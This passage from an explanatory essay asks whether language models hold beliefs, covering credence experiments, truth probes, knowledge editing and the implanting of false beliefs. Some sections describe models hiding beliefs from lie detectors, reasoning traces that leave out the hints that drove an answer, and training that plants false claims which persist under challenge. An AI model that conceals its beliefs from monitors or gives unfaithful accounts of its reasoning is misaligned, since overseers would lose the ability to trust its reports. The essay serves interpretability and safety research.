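Both models have the same instructions and a credence of 0.6, well above the threshold of 1/3, but the first nearly always screens the patient, while the second does so only slightly more than half the time. If their credence were 0.2, which is below the threshold, the first model would screen the patient 11% of the time and the second 41%. We can therefore use credence to predict the first model's behavior fairly well, but the second's much less well, and we can infer little about the second model's credence from what it does.

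This is a matter of degree, so there is no value of *b* at which a model starts to have beliefs. An interpretationist would have a strong case that the first model has beliefs and a weak case that the second does.

The other number, *a*, can make a model seem to contradict itself even though its choices are predictable. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that calls an event 60% likely but refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1. Suppose that for bets its *a* is −1.5 and its *b* is 1. Its chance of accepting is only about 0.40, and its credence would have to reach 0.69 before it accepted more often than not. The model isn't following the instructions, but we can still use its credence to predict which bets it will take. Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was a bet. They don't call this irrational, since someone who dislikes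 risk would do the same.

### Do newer models still contradict themselves?

Most of the well-known evidence of incoherence comes from older models. Smolin and Wilder cite studies from 2023 and 2024, the first of them on GPT-3, in which models made contradictory decisions when researchers described the same problem differently. They also cite a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues, in which models' bets did not match their stated confidence.

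In Smolin and Wilder's results, such effects of wording were clear in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, both from 2025, but largely absent from GPT-5.6 Terra, from 2026. The two older models are also less capable, so a small model released today might still have the problem.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a subtler gap between what models say and what they do. Suppose a model says that each of 200 patients has a 30% chance of a disease, and decides to treat half of them. If that 30% reflects all the model's information about who has the disease, it should be equally common among treated and untreated patients. If 40% of the treated patients have it and only 20% of the others do, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations,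 so that neither could influence the other. Across four medical settings, the models' decisions did reflect such extra information, though only a little in the strongest models.

A model could pass this test by stating random probabilities and making random decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that a model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. Neither test requires assumptions about how much the model values each outcome.

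Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used a stricter test. They checked whether a model's probabilities would lead it to accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose exactly one of two teams must win a match, and a model gives the first team a 0.6 probability of winning and the second 0.5. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first team wins, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. It would then pay $1.10 and get back exactly $1. They looked for contradictions like this in forecasts about politics, technology and other public events. They compared a model's answers to related questions across separate conversations, and also within a single conversation, where coherence is a weaker requirement.

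A model could fail this test and still be as predictable as Smolin and Wilder's strongest models. Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.41 in its negation are enough for a Dutch book, but an error of 0.01 would hardly affect a prediction about whether a model will screen a patient. A model can also reason its way to different conclusions in separate conversations, and Smolin and Wilder found that such reasoning changes its stated probabilities. A person who estimated the same probability on two days, without remembering the first answer, might well contradict herself too.

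Researchers can also test whether a model changes its credences correctly. Your credence before new evidence arrives should equal the average of the credences you might have afterward. If the planner thinks a traffic report is equally likely to move its credence to 0.9 or 0.5, its credence should already be 0.7. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Falck and colleagues, who found that language models broke this rule in simple statistical experiments.

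Filbry and colleagues likewise found that models without modern reasoning generally updated their probabilities incorrectly. Reasoning models did much better. They calculated the exact answer in simpler tasks and approximated it in harder ones when they could run code. This is good evidence that newer models can work out what their credences should be. But a student can calculate a probability correctly in an exam and ignore it when she buys a lottery ticket, so researchers also need to check whether a model acts on the probabilities it calculates.

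### Unstable answers and in-between belief

Even the best models sometimes give wrong or inconsistent answers, and some critics conclude that models have no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this kind of argument to a tutor's suspicion that a student has memorised the answers, because the student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Similarly, if a model answers a question correctly but fails when someone rewords it, we have less reason to think that the first answer came from a belief.

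Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence, but point out that they often have another explanation. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. People also make predictable mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two". They still believe that Noah built the ark, but the question didn't bring that belief to mind.

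Chalmers replies to the objection by considering each subject separately. Where a model consistently gives the same answer, it seems to have a belief, whether true or false. Where its answer changes from one prompt to another, it seems to make different judgements at different times without having a stable belief. Chalmers compares this to what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, when a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to. The planner might have no stable belief about whether the ring road is faster than the town centre, but that would be no reason to deny that it believes the bridge is closed.

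The reply would fail if a model's answers were unstable on nearly every subject, because the model would then have no stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models' answers are not that unstable, even on questions as uncertain as who the werewolf is.

Changeable answers can also come from a stable credence rather than an in-between belief. If the planner says "yes" half the time when asked whether the ring road is faster, it may have a stable credence of 0.5. A researcher could test this by asking it for a probability in several ways and offering it bets. If it keeps saying "about 50%", accepts bets at 2 to 1 on either side and refuses bets at 1 to 2, it is uncertain but its credence is stable. If its probability is 0.8 after one wording and 0.2 after another, it has no settled credence.

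### Accepting the prediction and denying the belief

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. For example, a clinic's spreadsheet might calculate each patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and medical history. It displays the risk, compares it with whatever threshold a doctor enters, and recommends whether to screen the patient. That single number would predict all the spreadsheet's outputs almost perfectly, but few people would say that the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill.

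An interpretationist can answer that we don't need beliefs to predict the spreadsheet, because we can read its formula. Nobody has a formula that simple for GPT-5.6 Terra, which also handles Werewolf and survey experiments and takes instructions in ordinary English. But this answer assumes interpretationism. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, or training that aimed at truth, can regard *z* as only a very good summary of a model's outputs.

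The hidden number might also not be a sincere credence. Smolin and Wilder set its scale by the probabilities that models state. If a model pretended, in all 16 answers, that patients were healthier than it took them to be, *z* would measure the pretence. The decisions alone would not reveal this, for the same reason that bets could not show whether the planner thought the bridge was closed or cared far more about minutes when it was closed. A model can also give consistent answers without a settled state behind them. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes how this could happen in a game of twenty questions, where the model secretly picks something for the user to guess. Its choice could change from a horse to a zebra halfway through without contradicting any answer it had given.

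Each question in the experiment was about a single yes-or-no fact, and the model answered it once. Smolin and Wilder don't claim that the results extend to an agent that spends a week on a project, and they leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. But researchers who want to look inside a model can use the results to decide what to look for. If some state in the network functions as *z*, changing it should shift the model's stated probability, its bets and its decision to screen the patient, all in the same direction.

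## Whether beliefs can be read from a model's activations

If some state inside the route planner works as its credence that the bridge is closed, researchers need a way to find it. They usually use a truth probe, which estimates whether a sentence is true from the activations a model computes for that sentence. With a reliable probe, an auditor could learn what a model takes to be true without trusting its answers.

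### How to train a truth probe

A researcher who wants a truth probe goes through five steps:

1. She collects statements that she can label with confidence, about half of them true and half false, such as "Leeds is in England" and "Leeds is in France".
2. She runs each statement through the language model and records the activations for its last word at one layer. Information flows only forwards through a text, so the activations for earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.
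3. She feeds these activations to the probe, without the statement itself, and the probe outputs a number from 0 to 1.
4. An algorithm adjusts the probe's own weights to bring its outputs closer to her labels. The language model's weights stay as they were.
5. She tests the probe on statements that she left out of the training.

The simplest probes are linear, which means that they learn a direction like the one in the earlier example about cities and turn each sentence's score into a probability:

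p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

"Leeds is in England" had a score of 5, which gives 0.99. "Leeds is in France" would have a score of −2, which gives 0.12.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe for Meta's model OPT 6.7b. They used 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained the probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned something more general than facts about particular subjects. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added a set of statements about capitals. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

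*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent probe that uses layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and reaches 94% on unambiguous statements. It concludes that by the middle of its processing the model is already working out whether a statement is true, even in some cases where its answer is wrong. The result doesn't establish this, because a probe can recover information that the model never uses.

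The accuracy figures may also overstate how well the method works. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues point out in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that many of these studies use artificial statements, so the studies' results may not apply to text that a model writes itself.

### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes further by adding "not" to some of the statements. A probe that classifies "The earth orbits the sun" as true should classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. Their probes had classified 81–83% of the scientific facts correctly, but they classified only 37–41% of the negated versions correctly, when guessing would have got about half right. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

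A probe that ignored the word "not" would have done even worse, because it would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original. Its accuracy would fall from 82% on the originals to 18% on the negations. The probes were responding to something more complicated than the statement with "not" removed, but it wasn't truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier. They trained new probes on the original version of every scientific fact in the test, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

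They compare this to a well-known problem with classifiers that recognise animals. If all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and all the camels on sand, the classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Adding pictures of cows on beaches could fix that problem, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more training on negations would probably give better probes. Their main worry is that researchers need statements they can label without controversy, and nearly all of these are also commonly believed, easy to check and consistent with textbooks. One of the "true" statements in Azaria and Mitchell's data was that humans have five senses, which is doubtful, since people also sense balance and temperature. A probe that tracked what textbooks say would match this label better than one that tracked the truth.

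Even a probe that picks up the right information may not give the model's credences, because its training rewards it for predicting whether statements are true, not for matching the model's credences. If a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of a group of statements and 95% of them are true, a well-trained probe will output 0.95. Similarly, a forecaster who gets all her stock tips from a reliably wrong uncle can do well by predicting the opposite of what he tells her, so her forecasts depend entirely on his views but don't express them.

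### A probe that needs no labels

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of sentences, each made up of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻. Whichever of the two is true, a probe that reads the model's beliefs should give them probabilities that add up to 1, and it should favour one of them. Training looks for a probe that keeps this loss low:

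loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term penalises a probe for inconsistency, and the second for low confidence. Without the second term, a probe could satisfy the first by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5.

Suppose that early in training a probe gives 0.8 to "Leeds is in England" and 0.3 to "Leeds is not in England". Its loss for this pair is

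(0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.3² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10

If it gave 0.5 to both, its loss would be 0 + 0.25, or 0.25. If it gave 0.99 to the first and 0.01 to the second, its loss would be 0.0001.

The loss would also be 0.0001 if the probe gave 0.01 to "Leeds is in England" and 0.99 to its negation. The loss is low whenever the probe separates the two sentences clearly, so researchers have to find out afterwards which side is "true". The method doesn't measure confidence either. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, so training will push it towards 0.99 and 0.01 even if the model's credence is 0.6.

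Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, slightly higher than those of the models' own answers. The method therefore seemed to find cases where a model represented the right answer but gave the wrong one. But accuracy was just 62% on GPT-J, the one model they tested with the decoder-only design of today's chatbots.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, using plain facts and their negations, the loss fell as low as 0.003, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because researchers may swap the labels "true" and "false" at the end. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it. A pair with exactly these values has a loss of about 0.001, so the probe had achieved a low loss by detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by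 subtracting the average activations of each group of sentences, but the adjustment was not enough on these data.

### Why so many properties pass for truth

A better adjustment might hide the word "not" from the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this would still not isolate truth, because for any claim *A* at all,

P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1

Suppose the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed is 0.9. Then the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.1. A probe that gave 0.9 to each such statement and 0.1 to its negation would be perfectly consistent and quite confident. A probe could be just as consistent and confident if it tracked what most people believe, what one particular person believes, or what scientists accept.

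Further logical tests, with "and" and "or", would rule out some of these alternatives, but they can't rule out all of them because false claims can also be consistent with each other. Questions about obscure but widely copied mistakes could rule out "commonly believed", though each test only excludes alternatives that someone has thought of.

Whatever a probe tracks, accuracy and consistency leave open whether the model uses it. For that, researchers have to change the activations.

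### Changing the board

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in a game from the list of earlier moves. They gave it no rules and never showed it a board, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

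The network might have predicted moves using a large collection of memorized patterns about which moves follow which. Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations, and the probes could read whether each square was empty, black or white. This was only a correlation, so they edited the activations until the probe gave a different reading for one square, then looked at which moves the network predicted.

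Suppose a row has a black disc on C4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on E4. Black can play E4 because this traps the white disc. Researchers then change the network's representation of D4 from white to black. If playing E4 would trap no white discs in another direction, the move is now illegal on the represented board, and a network that relies on that representation should stop predicting it. A network that used only patterns in the list of moves should still predict E4, because the list has not changed.

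The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when the edit produced a position that no legal game could reach. A probe that had only picked up something correlated with a square's colour would be very unlikely to have this effect.

The experiment is convincing partly because Othello is simple enough that the researchers knew exactly what the network ought to represent and what an edit should change. But the network used the board only to predict the next move, so we can't test whether it would also bet on the colour of D4 or tell someone about it. It also never had to distinguish the real board from one that somebody imagined or lied about.

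### Truth directions in larger models

Researchers can edit a language model's activations along the direction that a truth probe has found. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) did this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* to test whether models use such directions in reasoning. They gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", followed by a hypothesis, such as "In New York, days are shortest in December". They then moved the model's representation of the premise along the truth direction, towards true or false, and measured where the hypothesis fell along the same direction. Their results suggest that moving the premise affects the position of the hypothesis, as it should if the model uses the direction to draw inferences.

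*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports an effect on behaviour beyond labelling sentences. When researchers pushed a model's activations towards disbelief in an answer it had just given, the model became more likely to take the answer back, and more likely to continue and add a detail that could serve as a check, such as the birthplace of the person it had named. A person who began to doubt an answer might do the same.

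Schouten and colleagues also found that, although the probes generally responded to premises, irrelevant text often changed their outputs too. The probability a probe assigns to the hypothesis should depend on the premise, but not on a string of random letters or a sentence about an unrelated picture. The researchers measured each irrelevant effect as a multiple of the relevant one. If the premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and random letters raise it from 0.5 to 0.59, the error is 0.09 / 0.3, or 0.3. The size of the irrelevant effects depended on the model, the layer and the data.

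When a probe does respond, it is also unclear which belief it measures. Suppose the planner learned in training that the bridge is open and then reads a notice that it is closed. The probe might measure what the planner believed before the notice, what follows if the notice is right, or what the planner concludes after weighing the notice against everything else. Schouten and colleagues call these prior, conditional and marginal beliefs. An auditor who got "closed" from the probe would need to know which of these it measured, because a planner that has recognized the notice as a hoax could still represent what would follow if it were real.

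### One study of all four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Alessandro Corona Mendozza and Anders Søgaard tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, which is the running total of activations that each layer adds to, and on single attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens.

Large models did well on accuracy, because they were sensitive to truth, and on use, because steering their activations changed what they did. When Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on varied subjects, they found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which is evidence of uniformity. The models were only moderately coherent.

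How much the moderate coherence matters depends on which sentences the failures occur on. People also get confused by sentences with three negations, so failures there would be only weak evidence that the direction doesn't track truth. If the failures occurred on plain sentences with a single "not", as in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, the direction would probably be tracking something other than truth. A direction that works for plants is weaker evidence of uniformity if the probe was trained on cities, plants and numbers than if it was trained on cities alone, because varied training might lead the probe to combine several separate directions into one that fits them all.

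Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for attention heads particularly encouraging. The reason may be that each head does a fairly narrow job, while the residual stream mixes everything the network has computed so far about grammar, style and subject as well as truth. A head that deals mainly with whether a claim is true would then give a cleaner signal.

Mendozza and Søgaard think their results support the view that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, and they mention minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a belief by what causes it and what it leads a system to infer and do. A minimal version requires little beyond the core of that role, and a state that is mostly right and guides behaviour fills much of it. The results would not persuade someone who, like Smithies, thinks that a believer must be able to feel conviction, but Mendozza and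 Søgaard claim only that models can have beliefs if an account such as minimal functionalism is correct.

### Reading who lives where

A truth probe can only assess a sentence that a researcher supplies. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to recover propositions directly from a model's activations.

Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy." A researcher could train ordinary probes to detect the concepts *Greg*, *Laura*, *Peru* and *Italy* in its activations, but these probes would not show who lives where. The same problem arises in Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans*. The model must have some way to connect Greg with Peru, or it could not answer questions about where he lives.

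Feng and colleagues built on earlier evidence that the activations for each of these words have two parts, one for its content and one that works like a coloured tag:

activations("Greg") = content(Greg) + tag 1

activations("Peru") = content(Peru) + tag 1

activations("Laura") = content(Laura) + tag 2

activations("Italy") = content(Italy) + tag 2

A simple calculation can detect that the tags for a person and a country match, even though they are not identical. A propositional probe first finds all the names and countries in the text. For each country, it picks the name with the best-matching tag and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

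To check that the model uses the tags, Feng and colleagues swapped them between people and left the content unchanged. After a successful swap, a model that has read that Greg lives in Peru and another person lives in Italy should answer that Greg lives in Italy. The swap succeeded when they changed only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of the activations at each layer. They had found these dimensions in texts about two people, and the swap also worked in texts about three.

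They trained the probes on simple sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Each text contained six facts: where each of two people lived, what they did for a living and what they liked to eat. They scored each probe by dividing the number of propositions its list shared with the correct list by the number of different propositions on the two lists together. If a probe got five facts right and one wrong, the lists would share five of seven propositions, for a score of 0.71. The table compares the probes with asking the model, Tulu-2-13b, about each fact.

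| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, after the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

On ordinary texts, asking the model worked at least as well as using the probe. When an instruction or further training made the model's answers much less accurate or completely useless, the probe still recovered most of the facts. But the probe got all six facts right in only 55% of the short stories and 9% of the Spanish stories in the last row.

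Feng and colleagues also tested for gender bias, using texts that made clear, for instance, that a nurse was male and a CEO was female. The model's answers tended to follow the stereotype. The probe's readings followed it much less, but still showed some bias. Gender bias therefore seems to affect both how the model connects people with their attributes and how it answers questions about them. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of example and also found a part of the activations that tracks such connections.

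These results fit the earlier description of a lie, in which a model represents that Argentina won the World Cup but names France. They also weaken the claim that a model's false answers always come from ignorance. But the probe detects how the model represents what the text says. Greg is a character in a made-up passage, and the experiment didn't require the model to accept as true that he really lives in Peru. The passages also contained no denials or suppositions. If a story said that Greg had always wanted to live in Peru, a probe that matched names with countries might list him as living there.

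Models seem to distinguish between what is true and what someone believes. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) describe models reading that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup. Steele and colleagues trace this ability to two separable mechanisms in the network. A researcher who finds only that a model's activations link *cup* with *blue* therefore can't tell whether the model takes the cup to be blue or takes Anna to believe it is.

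### Sparse auto-encoders

All these probes look for something that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse auto-encoder doesn't need such a list. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from them. Its training keeps down a loss of roughly this form:

loss = error in rebuilding the activations + λ × (sum of the features)

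The second term penalises each active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The auto-encoder therefore learns to describe each set of activations with only a few features, many of which stand for something a person can recognise. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when a text or picture was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers increased this feature's activation, the model began to generate statements that it *was* the bridge.

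Features like this are evidence about a model's concepts, but they don't show which proposition the model represents or the model's attitude toward it, so Chalmers's complaint applies to them. Auto-encoders could help with the first stage of a propositional probe by finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the later stages need other methods.

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues argued, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that the representations a model can put into words form a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory of human consciousness, where it means a store whose contents are available to many mental processes at once. The claim bears on belief, whatever it implies about consciousness, because a belief about the bridge ought to be available for answering questions, planning routes and placing bets. But a workspace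 that held only a collection of separate concepts would have the same limits as a list of features. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether the workspace records which concept fills which role.

### Reasoning traces

A written reasoning trace, by contrast, consists of sentences, so it expresses whole propositions. It often expresses an attitude toward them too, as in "I'm fairly sure the bridge is closed, but suppose it isn't." Chalmers considers traces unreliable and incomplete, and later experiments have mostly supported him.

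In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark about which answer an expert favoured. Sometimes a model changed its answer to match the hint, which showed that the hint had influenced it. In those cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only about a quarter of the time. Someone who relied on the other traces would not have learned why the model changed its answer.

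In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer. At many points in each reasoning trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to its activations so far, by stopping it and making it answer immediately, and by having another model identify which answer the trace so far pointed to.

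On questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader could tell from the trace what the model would answer. The models kept writing as if they were still deciding. On a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance accuracy and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

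So a trace is a better record of a model's judgements when the model needs the trace to reach them. Backtracking and sudden realisations also occurred almost entirely in answers where the probe showed a large change, which suggests they are usually more than a learned style of writing. On the recall questions, researchers could stop the model early and cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy.

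The probe in this experiment learned to predict the answer that the model would *give*. On exam questions, where a model has no obvious reason to mislead anyone, that answer is a reasonable guide to what the model judges to be true. But if the shirt-selling chatbot planned to name France as champions, the same kind of probe would predict "France".

### When a model hides what it believes

To test whether a method can detect lies, researchers need models whose beliefs they already know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 reasoning models whose training had given them hidden beliefs that they contradicted in their answers. Cooney confirmed these beliefs from the models' reasoning traces and showed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Cooney then tested four lie detectors on the models: a model that read the traces, a method that used token probabilities, and two probes on activations.

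In tests on 31 models of very different sizes that lied only because a prompt told them to, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the probes and the token probabilities did much worse. Only the reader of traces still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing gets 0.5). Part of its success came from how Cooney chose the models, since a belief counted as confirmed only if someone could read it in the trace. A model that kept its belief out of the trace as well would be a harder test. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

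Role-play can also make probes fail. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 of their answers. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to pick out the false answers, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. The probes might be responding to whether an answer fits the character, or the role might have changed the models' own state. *When role playing do models believe what they say* offers some evidence of a small change. Playing a historical figure moved a model's truth readings a little towards the views of the time, but a model that had learned to speak as Darwin largely withdrew one claim reflecting those views when challenged.

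### What separates representing from believing

Suppose the planner has read "The bridge is closed" in three conversations. In the first, the sentence came from a council notice. In the second, a user asked what would happen if it were true, and in the third, it was a line in a short story. The planner might represent the proposition in all three, and a probe might find it each time, but the planner should reroute a van only in the first.

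A researcher could use these conversations to look for a state that marks the difference. If she found one, she could add it to the conversation about the short story and see whether the planner rerouted its vans, lowered its estimate of how many deliveries it could make and refused a bet that the bridge was open. If a single credence guides all three, as in Smolin and Wilder's account, they should change together. A representationalist would consider a state that produced all these changes a very good candidate for a belief. Experiments so far have carried out only parts of this test.

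None of these methods can show that a model held a belief before it read the test sentence. A truth probe works on the activations that a model computes while it reads a sentence, and reading it may lead the model to form a judgement. If a probe classifies "Leeds is in England" as true, that is therefore evidence of an occurrent judgement, not of a belief that the planner had already stored. To study the planner's dispositional beliefs, researchers have to change its weights and see what else changes.

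## Whether a model's beliefs can be changed, and how deep the change goes

If Maria hears that her restaurant has moved to Station Road, she walks a different way, gives her friends the new address and leaves home earlier. She still thinks the bakery is where it was, and she doesn't drop the new belief as soon as someone asks whether she is sure. Engineers who change a fact in a model's weights can look for the same pattern. This is a stronger test than observing the model, because the engineers choose the change and can work out in advance what should follow from it. A model that had only learned to output a new sentence would be unlikely to show the whole pattern.

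### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The best-known method for changing a single fact comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first had to find where a model stores the fact, which they did by causal tracing:

1. Researchers give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record its activations. It predicts "Paris".
2. They run the same text again with random noise added to the numbers for "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes unlikely.
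3. They repeat the noisy run many times. Each time they restore one activation to its original value and see how far "Paris" recovers.

The effect of an activation is

P("Paris" with noise and the activation restored) − P("Paris" with noise)

Suppose the noise cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.05, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.45. That activation has an effect of 0.40, so it carries much of the information the model needs to answer. The activations with large effects were mostly in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject, which here is "Tower".

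To edit the fact, Meng and colleagues treated a matrix of weights *W* in one of these layers as a lookup table. Its input *k* stands for the Eiffel Tower, and its output carries what the model retrieves about it. They worked out a new output *v* that would make the model predict "Rome", then added a correction Δ to the weights so that

(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*

while disturbing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. The same recipe can make Emmanuel Macron the president of England, in an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

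A good edit has to generalise to other wordings of the question. It also has to be specific, leaving other facts unchanged, such as the Louvre being in Paris. Ordinary further training made the model GPT-J give the new answer every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of the test questions about neighbouring subjects wrong. Meng and colleagues' method did much better on the two requirements combined.

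But it works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may therefore leave it out when asked for Rome's famous landmarks. Maria would not make this mistake about her restaurant. However, models can have the same trouble with facts from ordinary training, so this failure doesn't show that the edited fact is shallower than the model's other knowledge.

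If researchers edit a model to treat Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son, it should also treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested consequences like this in 2023 and found that editing methods did not produce them consistently.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes how later methods still build on causal tracing. But Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, because researchers can often change a fact by editing weights in layers other than those it identifies. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored where they made the edit. This matters mainly to a representationalist who wants to locate the belief in the model.

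### Training on invented documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a less targeted method. To make Llama 3.3 70B believe that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, that treated 450°F as standard. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did the same separately for 23 other false claims.

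They compared this with two cheaper methods. One was a system prompt, the best of 20 written to be as convincing as possible. The other was AlphaEdit, a descendant of Meng and colleagues' technique. They measured how deeply a model believed each claim in three ways:

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
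- *Robustness*: it keeps to the claim when someone tells it to scrutinise its beliefs, or argues against it.
- *Internal representation*: its activations for the claim resemble its activations for things it learned normally.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one part or consequence of a claim without the rest. The system prompt did well on generality, but the models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Document training did well on both generality and resistance to challenge. Models trained this way mostly kept the false claim even after being warned that their training had included something false. In a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, some tried to persuade it that the claim was true.

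To test whether the trained models might only be pretending, Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that each claim was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when it was also told to examine its own reasoning, whereas the document-trained models mostly continued to treat the claims as true.

Robustness is an awkward measure of belief, though, because a believer should change their mind when given good evidence, and Claude was pointing out real contradictions. When Slocum and colleagues made a document-trained reasoning model think for longer, it rarely rejected the claim it had been trained on. In one trace, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe. The models also learned about as well from documents that named no people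 or institutions as from documents that cited famous ones, whereas Maria would want to know who was recommending the higher temperature.

### How plausible the falsehood is

The depth of an implanted belief depended heavily on what the model already took to be true. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four kinds. For the last column of the table, they implanted claims in a smaller model and trained a strict probe to find any direction in its activations that separated the implanted claims from true statements.

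| Kind of false claim | Example | After document training, when challenged | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In two of five cases |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
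| Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The probe may have detected the wording of the invented documents rather than disbelief, since they used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do. The models' behaviour is better evidence. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it. This looks like Schwitzgebel's in-between believing.

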